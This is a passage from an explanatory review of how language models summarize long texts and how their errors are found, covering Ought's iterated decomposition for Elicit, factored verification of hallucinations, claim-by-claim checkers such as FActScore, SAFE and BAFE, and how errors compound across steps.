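This method can correct a misreading if the right sentence is available. It is less likely to recover an overlooked clue, because above the first level the program chooses only from sentences it has already selected.

Citations are another way to keep a link to the source. *sui-1* (2026) describes a system that instructs the model to preserve citations when it merges partial summaries. Ou and Lapata had less success using citations to choose passages, partly because the model had trouble citing accurately. Citing the right passage also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) includes a case in which the model found a relevant passage but wrote a claim that went beyond it. The claim entered the summary and led the model to choose the wrong answer.

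*NexusSum* (2025) uses a model to turn dialogue, one source of confusion, into ordinary narrative prose before any merging begins. It reports improvements of up to 30%, with particularly strong results on BookSum. However, BookSum is a doubtful test of newer models, because Chang and colleagues found that GPT-4 could complete several of the benchmark's reference summaries from their opening words.

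### Reading the whole book at once

A model that can read a whole novel does not have to merge summaries, but reading so much at once causes other errors. In Ou and Lapata's test, the average book was only slightly longer than the model's limit, so the one-pass version usually read nearly all of it. It still scored seven points below plain merging on PRISMA, although the two were about equally accurate on the one novel the researchers checked by hand.

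*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) describes this trade-off. Splitting a text loses whatever depends on connections between chunks, and combining the answers introduces more errors. Reading everything together avoids both problems, but the model makes more errors as the text gets longer. Splitting can do better if those errors grow faster than the length and few connections cross the chunk boundaries. In such cases, a weaker model working in chunks significantly outperformed a more advanced model reading in one pass. Novels don't fit the second condition well, because their plots depend on connections between distant chapters.

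Models reading in one pass also tend to neglect the middle of a text. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found this in every model it tested before further training, although the reference summaries drew evenly on the whole document in all but one dataset. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that researchers have tried summarizing in levels as a remedy, with mixed success. Merging does not guarantee even coverage either, since OpenAI's labelers complained that its summaries concentrated on the early parts of books.

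Long inputs can also make a single question harder to answer. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize*, models answered questions either from a full document or from a summary of about 460 tokens that a Claude model had written after seeing the question. The summary raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, to 97.4%, for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and by 20.4 points for Qwen3.5-Flash. These gains may not apply to summaries of whole novels, which have to be useful without a specific question to focus on.

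*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after reading well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory. The summaries based on the full text usually won, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other works, the summaries from memory did better in many of the comparisons. Models judged the summaries, and the study did not include merging. A one-pass summary also has no lower-level summaries beneath it, so a reader who doubts a statement has to search the whole book for its source.

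## How do developers find and repair the failing step when a model reads scientific papers?

OpenAI's researchers improved their book summaries mainly by training the model further, and when their last large model got worse, they couldn't work out why. Ought mostly changed the program that called the model rather than the model itself, a method Reppert and colleagues call iterated decomposition. They developed it for Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about academic papers, and used texts short enough that people could work out the right answers in advance.

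Ought's co-founder, Stuhlmüller, described Elicit as a bet on splitting tasks into pieces that people can understand. He thought this might be a safer way to build powerful systems than training a model end to end, if it could scale as well. Accuracy therefore mattered as much as visibility, because a method that was easy to supervise but gave worse answers would have failed.

### The loop and the trace viewer

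The method is a loop of five steps. The developer repeats the last four until the program works well or the time and computing budget run out:

1. The developer writes a minimal program for the task. To find out what placebo a medical trial used, the program could pick the most relevant paragraph of the paper and ask the model to answer from it.
2. The developer runs the program on papers that have gold-standard answers.
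3. The developer, or a model, scores the results.
4. The developer opens the record of a wrong answer and looks for the step that failed. The program may have picked the wrong paragraph, or it may have picked the right one and the model misread it.
5. The developer changes that step, for example by splitting it further, giving it more context, rewording the instructions or having the model reason before it answers.

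The fourth step is hard to do by hand, because one run can involve hundreds or thousands of calls to the model. Ought built an open-source tool for this called the Interactive Composition Explorer, or ICE. As a program runs, ICE records the inputs and outputs of each function, including the exact instructions the model received. The developer can browse the calls as an expandable tree, in the order they ran, and open any of them to see its inputs, output and code. A sortable table lists all the calls to one function. If a program uses the model to answer the same question about every paragraph of a paper, the developer can compare the answers in this table and look for the one that should have been "yes".

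Reppert and colleagues point out that supervising steps could also mean catching errors during a run, deciding whether to trust a result, or producing a training signal, but they did none of these. Their supervisor was a developer with gold-standard answers, so their results don't show whether a person could find the failing step in an answer that nobody had checked.

To establish the right answers, two workers on a data-labeling platform wrote separate answers, and a trusted Ought worker turned them into a final one, usually after substantial changes. The team later found and corrected more errors while using these answers.

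### Did the trial use a placebo?

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign participants at random to groups, called arms, and compare the results. A placebo imitates the treatment without its active ingredient, so participants can't tell which arm they are in. People who review medical evidence want to know whether a trial used a placebo, and what it was, before deciding how much to trust the results. Ought picked this question partly because it was fairly easy and decomposition seemed likely to succeed.

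The developers started with Elicit's existing method. A small ranking model, monoT5, chose the paragraph most relevant to the question, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, answered from that paragraph alone. On 48 test trials, the method was right 71% of the time about whether there was a placebo. It described the placebo acceptably in only 25% of the 20 trials that had one.

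In all 14 wrong classifications, the model missed a placebo. Each time, the selection step had failed to find the passage that most clearly stated there was one. In ten trials, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. In the other four, it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the model didn't conclude that there was one. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, for example, the program chose a sentence comparing the outcomes of the vitamin C and placebo groups. It missed a passage elsewhere in the paper that described the placebo as 5% dextrose in water. Better instructions for the answering step could have helped with at most those four trials, because in the other ten that step received no evidence of a placebo.

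The team's new program approached the question in two ways. One copied the reasoning the developers used when they read papers themselves: list the arms, describe each one, decide whether any looks like a placebo, and check whether participants could have seen through it. The other asked the model about every paragraph separately and combined the answers with a simple rule. If any paragraph indicated that there was no placebo, the answer was no. Otherwise, a single "yes" was enough. A simplified run on a trial of the antibiotic azithromycin went like this:

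| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| What were the arms? | Azithromycin and placebo |
| What did each arm receive? | The antibiotic, or the same liquid without the drug in an identical bottle |
| Does either arm look like a placebo? | Yes |
| Could participants tell which arm they were in? | Yes |
| Verdict from the arms | Unclear |
| Was there a placebo, according to each paragraph? | Yes for one paragraph, unclear for another, and so on |
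| Verdict from the paragraphs | Yes |
| Combined verdict | Yes |

The fourth result is wrong because the bottles were identical. Whenever the model's answers about the trial arms included a likely placebo, it also answered that participants might have been able to identify the placebo, and the verdict became "unclear".

The whole program still classified 47 of 48 trials correctly (98%). The traces showed that almost all of the improvement came from asking about each paragraph rather than from the steps that copied human reasoning. Someone who had only the scores could easily have credited those steps instead, since they looked more thoughtful.

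Reppert and colleagues then tried a rule that didn't use a language model. It answered "no placebo" if the paper contained words such as "open-label", and otherwise answered "placebo" if it found words such as "placebo". The rule got 94% of the trials right, only two fewer than the full program. So a word search could achieve most of the gain in classification.

Describing the placebos was harder. The keyword rule copied the first sentence that contained a matching word, and only two of its 20 descriptions were acceptable. The original program had failed on 15, and in 14 of those it never tried to describe a placebo because it had already decided there was none. Fixing classification alone would not have been enough, because the chosen paragraphs also lacked the details needed for a description, which are often scattered through a paper. The new program therefore had the model compare paragraphs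 two at a time to find the most relevant ones, then answer from those together. This raised the score to 13 of 20 (65%).

The team also tried giving the model as much of the paper as would fit, which produced six acceptable descriptions, seven fewer than with decomposition. The difference could still be due to chance, with a p-value of 0.06 (the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equally good). It also reflects the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, including its answer. Many papers are longer than that, so decomposition was often compared with a model that had read only part of the paper.

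### How many participants followed the treatment?

In the second case study, the task was to identify the experiments in a paper, the arms of each experiment, and how well the participants in each arm adhered to the treatment. Poor adherence can make a treatment look weaker than it is. In Ought's experience, only about half of recent trial reports include a standard flow diagram with this information, and the diagrams are often incomplete.

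Elicit's original method got 53% of 135 adherence answers right. A program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored higher, at about 59%, because the papers gave adherence information for only 56 of the arms.

The original method answered "not mentioned" for 51 of those 56 arms. The developers traced every one of these misses to selection, since the chosen paragraph lacked the answer. To measure how much selection reduced accuracy, they replaced that step with the correct passages and left the rest of the program unchanged. Accuracy rose to 77%, which gave them a reason to work on selection first, though nearly a quarter of the answers would still be wrong even with perfect selection.

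One repair was to train a small model to recognize relevant paragraphs. The team used several weak classifiers to find likely examples in thousands of papers, and experts corrected the results. This worked well, but it needed new data for each question and made the step harder to interpret.

The repair they kept needed no new training. The original instructions told the model to write "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" if it couldn't answer. For each paragraph, the new selection step calculated how probable the model found that sentence:

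score = exp((1/t) × sum of log p(token | all the text before it))

Here t is the number of tokens in the sentence, and the score is a kind of average probability per token. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9, which suggests that the paragraph is irrelevant. A score of 0.4 suggests that the model gives more probability to other text, so the paragraph is worth keeping. The developers used one cutoff for all their questions.

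This helped with a common monoT5 mistake, choosing a paragraph about adherence in the wrong arm. The share of relevant paragraphs that the program found rose from 9% to 76%. Adherence accuracy rose much less, to 61%, because the answering step often left out necessary details. For example, when the correct answer included an average daily intake of about 400 kcal, the model wrote only that compliance was good. The team then added worked examples from experts to the instructions, each with a question, a passage and a good answer, and accuracy reached 70%.

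Other additions helped less or did harm:

| Version of the program | Experiments | Arms | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 40% | 55% | 53% |
| New selection | 55% | 78% | 61% |
| New selection, then pruning | 60% | 70% | 54% |
| New selection with worked examples of selecting | 65% | 72% | 55% |
| The same, then pruning | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| New selection, with context added to paragraphs | 65% | 75% | 54% |
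| New selection, with worked examples of answering | 70% | 86% | 70% |

In the pruning step, the model reread all the selected paragraphs together and kept only those it judged necessary. On the question about experiments, this raised the share of kept paragraphs that were relevant from 14% to 29%, but the program found only 54% of the relevant paragraphs, down from 77%. Losing a relevant paragraph usually matters more than keeping an irrelevant one, because the model can ignore irrelevant text to some extent.

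Adding context was meant to clarify passages that make no sense alone by inserting explanations in brackets, such as the name of the trial that "it" referred to. This gave better results than the new selection step for experiments, but not for arms. Most passages about adherence were already clear, and adding context to them mainly caused confusion.

A developer who fixes one step has to test the whole program again, because even the successful repairs changed which mistakes the program made. With the best version, missed information fell from 51 cases to 18 and hallucinations from four to none. But the program reported finding adherence information in 12 arms where there was none, up from six, and included irrelevant details in six answers, up from one. In four cases it answered a different question. For one study of alcohol, it wrote that the participants arrived sober and watched a documentary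 about South Africa. The expected answer was that adherence was probably 100%, since the study took two hours.

The improvement from 53% to 70% has a p-value of 0.006, but that calculation treats all 135 answers as independent. Many came from the same papers, so the true p-value is somewhat higher, as Reppert and colleagues acknowledge. The best version beat the program that always answers "not mentioned" by only about 12 points.

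### A test on unfamiliar papers

The developers had designed the placebo steps after reading papers from the same kind of trial, so good results on such papers don't show that the steps would work elsewhere. For a broader test, Ought ran the best program from the adherence study on QASPER, a dataset of 5,049 questions about research papers on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language). Researchers in the field wrote the questions, and other experts answered them. Ought sampled 100 questions, leaving out any that required a table or figure.

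Elicit's original method answered 38% of questions correctly. The new selection step raised this to 55%, and adding worked examples of answering raised it to 69%. Pruning lowered the selection result slightly, to 53%. The methods ranked in the same order as they had on adherence, so the best method's result there is less likely to have been luck. This is also the best evidence that the approach works beyond medical trials.

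The worked examples came from QASPER, so the program still needed some expert answers in the new field. Human scorers judged whether each answer meant the same as an expert's, because the dataset's usual measure, word overlap, gives no credit for "true" when the expert wrote "yes". By word overlap, the best program scored 32%, up from 15%.

Not every repair carried over in this way. The new selection step alone did worse than the original method on placebos, scoring 65% on classification and 10% on description. With only 20 descriptions, one answer changes the score by five points, so the test is too small to show how much worse it was. The appendix describes a placebo test of 61 trials in 47 papers, but the classification results cover 48 trials, and Reppert and colleagues don't explain the difference.

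The case studies give good reason to use traces when deciding what to fix, but weaker reason to use decomposition itself. The researchers say the steps improved performance mostly by helping the model use long papers. This benefit should shrink as models become able to read more at once.

### Did training on outcomes win?

Reppert and colleagues believed process supervision was ahead in early 2023 because models were still too weak to do complex tasks in a single call. They predicted that without better tools and infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance. They also expected models to take over the developer's job in time, splitting the tasks, diagnosing the errors and revising the program, at first between runs and later during them.

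Some early evidence favored process supervision. In 2023, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported better results in mathematics from feedback on each reasoning step than from feedback on the final answer. However, the feedback was used to train a model and did not involve a program of separate calls like Ought's. By early 2025, the leading reasoning models learned mainly from rewards for final answers that a computer could verify.

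Elicit, by then a separate company, did not dispute that this would work. Its January 2025 essay *Against RL* predicts that people will be amazed when more advanced reinforcement learning succeeds with language models, but rejects the technique as the wrong way to structure learning. Elicit's blog summarizes the objection as reinforcement learning "cannot deliver safe, long-term intelligence", which higher test scores would not settle.

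Elicit kept the steps separate in its products. Reports, which it introduced in early 2025, searches for papers, screens them, extracts data and writes an overview, and users can inspect and edit each intermediate step. The Singapore Management University library distinguishes tools built as handcrafted workflows from tools whose models were trained end to end for research, and the two kinds were competing for the same users.

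Elicit had 17 researchers with PhD-level expertise grade nearly 150 reports in their own fields to compare its reports with those of other research tools. It concluded that its own were best. But Elicit ran the comparison itself, and the products differed in more than whether they used fixed steps, so the result can't show whether the forecast is correct.

Elicit also came to depend on models that other companies had trained. In December 2025, it tested several of them on extracting data and writing reports and found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. A company could use models trained largely on outcomes inside a process that people could follow, although outcome supervision and process supervision had been treated as competing approaches in the forecast.

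The prediction about automation has held up better. In December 2025, Elicit launched a Research Agent that turns a user's request into a "systematic program" and runs it, so a model now writes steps that an Ought developer would once have written (Elicit, 2025). According to Elicit's current help page, the agent can also give independent parts of a question to up to ten sub-agents at a time. Users can watch which sources it consults and click a citation to open the source.

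Elicit kept a more fixed procedure for systematic reviews, which try to find and combine all the studies on a question. In May 2026, Elicit updated its systematic review product to support PRISMA 2020, a set of reporting guidelines that require reviewers to document their searches and their reasons for excluding papers. Separate steps are useful here even if a single model call would be equally accurate, because the reviewer has to report them. Elicit still describes its approach as process supervision, alongside a method for checking individual claims.

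In July 2026, Elicit opened these stages to other companies' agents. It said users can combine the stages as a task requires and keep a high level of rigor, because it has validated each one separately. This claim calls for caution, because in the placebo and adherence studies, improving one step changed the errors made by the next, and some additions that seemed helpful made the final answers worse.

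The reported accuracy of the blocks also varies with who measured it. In March 2025, Elicit reported that its systematic review tool extracted data with 94–99% accuracy. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* (2026), a conference abstract by staff of Elicit and the drug company Pfizer, gives 95.6%. *Evaluating the AI Tool Elicit as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer* (2025), an academic study of 602 data points from 43 papers, found 81.4%. Human reviewers scored 86.7% in the same study, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that the task was harder in this study and that Elicit was not clearly worse at it than people.

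Reported results differ more for search. Elicit says that a single search found 95% of the studies included in 888 medical reviews by Cochrane. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* tested Elicit on four published reviews, where it found an average of only 37.9% of the included studies, compared with 93.5% for the original searches. The tests used different reviews and possibly different versions of Elicit, so the results don't directly contradict each other, and the search may well have improved. Still, finding the right material had failed more often than any other step in Ought's own programs.

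This evidence doesn't cleanly test the forecast, which applied only if tools for process supervision stayed poor, and they improved. A fairer test would give the same current model the same papers with and without the separate steps, but Elicit's published comparisons were between different models or products. Clearly, though, the people looking at the steps have changed from developers to users. Ought's developers could recognize a selection failure because they had the correct answer beside the wrong one. An Elicit user who reads "not mentioned" has no correct answer to compare it with, and the model may have reported correctly on the only paragraph it received. Citations let the user check what the answer includes, but they don't point to a paragraph that the program never selected.

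## What does checking a summary claim by claim catch, and what does it miss?

Few Elicit users will check every citation in a summary against its source. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023), who worked at Elicit, had a language model do this checking to find out how often models hallucinate when summarizing several papers at once.

Even a true claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not support it. For example, if a paper described how a city introduced a transport policy, a summary could not add that the city wanted to become more sustainable unless the paper said so.

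### One summary, step by step

This example and both its studies are invented. A user asks whether naps help memory, and the model has two abstracts. In Abe's study, 40 students learned a list of words. Those who then napped recalled more words that evening, but a week later both groups recalled the same number. Bell's abstract describes a test of whether naps help older adults remember faces, but gives no results. The model writes: "Abe studied 40 students and found that those who napped recalled more words that evening. Bell found that naps helped older adults remember faces."

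Factored verification then goes through five steps:

1. A model lists the claims in the summary.
2. In a separate call for each claim, a model compares it with the source and estimates the probability that the source supports it.
3. The program multiplies these probabilities to get one for the whole summary.
4. For each unsupported claim, a model explains what is wrong. The program joins the explanations into a factored critique.
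5. The model that wrote the summary receives the critique and corrects those claims, keeping everything else the same.

| Claim (invented) | Probability | Critique |
|---|---|---|
| Abe studied 40 students | 0.98 | none |
| Students who napped recalled more words that evening | 0.95 | none |
| Bell found that naps helped older adults remember faces | 0.10 | The abstract gives the aim of the study but no result |

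Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.09 for the whole summary. The model then changes the last sentence to "Bell set out to test whether naps help older adults remember faces". If the new claim gets 0.95, the summary's overall probability rises to 0.88. According to Elicit's blog post *Factored Verification*, the program leaves a summary alone if it finds no errors, so the model doesn't get a chance to "correct" true statements.

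Multiplying the claims' scores assumes that the claims are independent. It also penalizes long summaries, since twenty claims at 0.95 each give a product of 0.36. George and Stuhlmüller used the product in a benchmark test but counted unsupported claims for summaries of real papers.

### How well did it detect hallucinations?

The benchmark was HaluEval, which Li and colleagues published in 2023. Each item in its summarization test has a document and two summaries, one of which contains a subtle hallucination, so guessing would be right about half the time. George and Stuhlmüller used 1,000 items to choose the probability threshold that separates good summaries from bad ones, and tested the method on 4,000 others.

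| Checking model | Whole summary, verdict only | Whole summary, reasoning first | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.5% | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 75.5% | 76.2% |

The 76.2% was a record at the time, but splitting the summary into claims added little, because GPT-4 did almost as well when it reasoned about the whole summary. (George and Stuhlmüller suspect that a quirk of the instructions caused GPT-4's 30.9%.) Splitting helped ChatGPT much more. It scored only 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single call, so most of its gain came from checking each claim in a separate call.

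The team then had four models summarize the abstracts of eight papers for each of 200 anonymized questions from Elicit users. To save computing power, they treated each sentence as one claim, checked only sentences with citations, and gave the checker only the cited abstracts. The check would therefore have missed an invented statement without a citation.

| Model that wrote the summary | Reported hallucinations per summary | Estimated true number | Summaries with at least one reported |
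|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.93, then 0.74 after revision | 0.62, then 0.49 | 54%, then 42% |
| GPT-4 | 1.26, then 0.69 | 0.84, then 0.46 | 63%, then 40% |
| Claude 2 | 2.32, then 1.43 | 1.55, then 0.95 | 83%, then 72% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35, then 1.86 | 1.57, then 1.24 | 87%, then 82% |

These results are for models from 2023. The errors were often subtle, such as a slightly exaggerated finding or a claim that cited two papers when only one supported it. In one published example, GPT-4 flagged a statement that family doctors in a British funding scheme had secured shorter waiting times for their patients. The cited abstract described a study of that question but did not report the result, so the statement contained the same mistake as the invented summary of Bell's study.

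### Where people came in

The estimated numbers are two-thirds of the reported ones because of a small check by hand. The team inspected about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all of the "supported" ones but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones.

The agreement on supported claims is less reassuring than it looks because a person and the checker can overlook the same error. Elicit reports that people in this sample at first missed over half of the real hallucinations and noticed them only after reading the model's reasoning, so the true rates could be higher than the estimates. Elicit could not easily have settled the matter by hiring others. When it gave academic claims to contractors without expertise in the field, they agreed on which ones were unsupported only 38% of the time.

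The correction also came from GPT-4's verdicts, while ChatGPT judged all of the Claude summaries. The choice of judge makes a large difference, as the unadjusted counts in the paper's appendix show:

| Summary written by | Critique written by | Hallucinations, ChatGPT judging | Hallucinations, GPT-4 judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | no critique | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.98 |
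| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | no critique | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | not reported | 0.51 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, GPT-4 wrote the more accurate first drafts. With GPT-4 as the judge, ChatGPT did. The main results average the two judges, so they are poor evidence that ChatGPT hallucinated less. (GPT-4's published average of 1.26 also looks like a slip, since 0.84 and 1.55 average 1.20.)

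The benefit of revision is also less certain when the same model writes the critique and judges the result. When ChatGPT critiqued its own summaries, revision lowered the error count from 0.97 to 0.66 with ChatGPT as the judge, but raised it slightly with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's critiques lowered the count with either judge, though by much less when ChatGPT was judging.

Critiques of the whole summary did worse. When George and Stuhlmüller asked GPT-4 for very harsh, detailed feedback on its summary's accuracy and then for a revision, the reported number of hallucinations rose from 1.55 to 2.13.

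### FActScore and SAFE

Other researchers were splitting texts in the same way to check them against general knowledge. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked models for biographies of 183 people and split them into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is a simple proportion:

FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text

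The researchers average this over all the biographies a model writes, excluding cases where it declines to answer. Checking whole sentences would have been too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

Annotators checked the facts against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. Two annotators labeled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, depending on the model. Checking dates, jobs and nationalities is presumably easier than judging whether a summary exaggerates a scientific finding.

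Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. With the best checker for each model, it came within two percentage points of the human scores. That accuracy applies to the average, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than the smaller model they tested, but it mostly erred by accepting false ones, so its averages were often too high. A developer ranking models can accept mistakes that cancel out, but those mistakes can still mislead a reader who wants to know which sentence is wrong.

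SAFE, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, uses web searches instead of a single Wikipedia page. It rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, checks whether the fact is relevant, runs several searches and gives a verdict. VentureBeat reported that its verdicts matched human ratings for 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged SAFE right in 76, and they described its performance as superhuman. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

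If SAFE and the human raters were right whenever they agreed, these figures would put SAFE's accuracy at about 93%. A later test was less favorable. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three annotators with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies, and compared the majority verdict with three automatic checkers:

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per text | Time per text |
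|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE, the paper's own method, checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search for any fact that Wikipedia does not support. FActScore did worst, mainly because it checked only the subject's own Wikipedia page. For example, the actor Lanny Flaherty's page does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore rejected a correct statement about the film.

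### Summaries that mislead without a false claim

In the invented example, the revised summary passes every check but leaves out that the benefit of napping had disappeared a week later, which is probably the most useful finding in either abstract. A claim checker examines only the claims in the summary, so it misses this omission.

Min and colleagues give a real example, a biography of Mary I of England. Its facts were accurate, but it described how Mary lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she regained it and became queen. A text like this can get a high FActScore, and a model can improve its score by writing less. To find omissions, someone also has to decide what a good text should include and check for it.

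Every fact also counts equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong account of why someone is famous. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built with openly available models, keeps this equal weighting. In *FABLES*, which had readers assess 130 summaries of recent novels, readers often complained about missing events, details and themes. Even the strongest models gave too much space to the endings of books. Checking claims one at a time would reveal neither problem.

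A summary can also tell a false story even if each of its claims is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Mike, who is violent toward Amy. She leaves him and later goes out with John. A summary that puts the outing first suggests that Amy provoked the violence, although each event did happen.

To test checkers on such cases, they split accurate summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had a model write each new sequence as a smooth story. They then measured how often each checker scored a true summary above a false one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore, using GPT-4o mini, got 50.5%. The same model got 64.2% when it read the whole summary, which was still poor but the best result of any existing checker. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also compares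 the order of events with the source, and it scored more than eight points higher than the other methods that split texts.

How finely a text is split therefore affects which errors a checker can find. George and Stuhlmüller's checker examined whole sentences, so it was able to catch summaries that implied a link between two independent findings. If a program had split those sentences into one claim per finding, each claim might have passed.

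### Claims that change when they stand alone

Splitting a sentence into claims can also remove context needed to check them. A checker can't verify "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film the original sentence was about. There is no agreed size for a claim, either. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" could be one claim or three, and cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 33, depending on the method.

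Adding context to every claim would make the claims long again. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes treating missing context as a problem only if including it would change the verdict from true to false or vice versa.

Newer splitting methods try to repair claims as they split the text. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a small language model to replace pronouns with names, restore links of time, cause and comparison, add background where a claim needs it, and then check that the result is specific enough to verify.

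Splitting a text into claims can be quite reliable. For *VetScore* (2026), a checker for answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined 120 splits by hand and found problems in 11, most often a slight change of meaning. None of the splits invented or dropped a claim, and correcting the 11 changed their scores by an average of only 0.07. But this tested whether the claims matched the text, and a set of accurate claims can still leave out what the text implied. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that would guarantee that a split preserves the truth of the original claim.

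### When does splitting help the checker?

Splitting a statement into separate claims should make it easier to catch the errors that a claim checker can detect. One reason, according to *CREDENCE* (2026), is that when the evidence strongly supports two parts of a statement but contradicts the third, a checker reading the whole statement may overlook the contradiction. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern among its errors, where unsplit statements were accepted on partial evidence. The verdicts on the parts must then be combined with care, because under a majority vote, two true parts would outvote the false one.

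But splitting does not always improve the results. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, combined three splitting methods with three checkers on four sets of texts. These are some of their results in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported ones:

| Texts | Checker | No split | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
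| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore (weak) | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck (stronger) | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini (strongest) | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting generally helped weak checkers and long texts, and harmed strong checkers and short texts. FActScore's method, which splits most finely, tended to produce repetitive or vague claims. VeriScore's, which keeps only claims that someone could verify, tended to leave out context. Hu and colleagues describe the trade-off with a formula:

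gain = A(piece) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on a piece or on the whole text, e is the chance of an error from searching for evidence once, and E is the chance of an error from splitting the text and searching for every piece. In an invented example, e is 5% and E is 15%. A weak checker that judges 80% of pieces but only 60% of whole texts correctly gains 11 percentage points from splitting. A strong checker that judges 90% of pieces and 85% of whole texts correctly loses about 4.

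Hu and colleagues did not measure E and e separately, so the formula's explanation of the pattern is unproven. In another experiment, they made texts by combining one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o split each one into a set number of claims. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences. They also repaired some of the damage by having a model review FActScore's splits for errors and revise them, which raised accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%.

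Other studies advise against splitting by default. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting numerical claims into questions made checking worse, because some of the questions drew the model toward side issues.

The evidence a checker receives may matter as much as the checker's strength. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims raised the F1 score by about 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim had its own matching evidence. (F1 is high only if a checker finds most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms.) When every smaller claim came with the same evidence, splitting made almost no difference on that dataset and lowered the score by about 0.07 on another.

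### Recent checkers and hallucination rates

Claim checkers work best where the evidence is easy to find and the question is precise. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which compares financial claims with companies' filed data and gives the arithmetic to a program that solves logical constraints. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92.

Claims about novels are much harder to check. The best checker in *FABLES*, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its input, had an F1 score of only 58.2 out of 100 for finding false claims. Refuting half of the false claims that the researchers analyzed required indirect reasoning about the story. The checkers did worse with the passages that readers had picked out as evidence than with the entire book, which suggests that checking even a single claim may need a lot of context. These results date from early 2024,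 so later models may do better.

Hallucination rates for general facts have fallen a lot since 2023. Zhao and colleagues used BAFE to check texts by GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They found support for 94.5% of the facts in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. For descriptions of things other than people, the figures were 98.1% and 96.9%. They attribute the decline with length mainly to the model running out of facts it can state reliably. ChatGPT's 58.3% is not directly comparable, because the annotators who checked its facts could use only Wikipedia.

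BAFE measured error rates between 5.5% and 9.5% in the biographies, but it had disagreed with people on 10.7% of facts. The difference between short and long texts is more reliable than the error rates themselves, because the same checker measured both.

Rarer errors also make a checker's warnings less useful. Suppose 5% of claims are false and a checker is right about 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it will flag 45 of the 50 false ones, along with 95 true ones. About two-thirds of its warnings will be false alarms, compared with one-third in Elicit's 2023 manual check.

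## When do errors multiply across steps, and when can they be corrected?

A reader may put up with one false claim in twenty, but some tasks fail if any one of hundreds of steps goes wrong. The simplest model of error accumulation covers this case. It assumes that every step must be right and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. If each step succeeds with probability p, then:

chance that all n steps are right = p^n

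OpenAI's book summarizer ran about 220 tasks for an average book. If each task had a 99% chance of being right, the whole tree would have about an 11% chance of containing no mistakes. At 99.9% per task, that chance would be about 80%. Reaching 95% would require each task to be right about 99.98% of the time.

### What the simple formula leaves out

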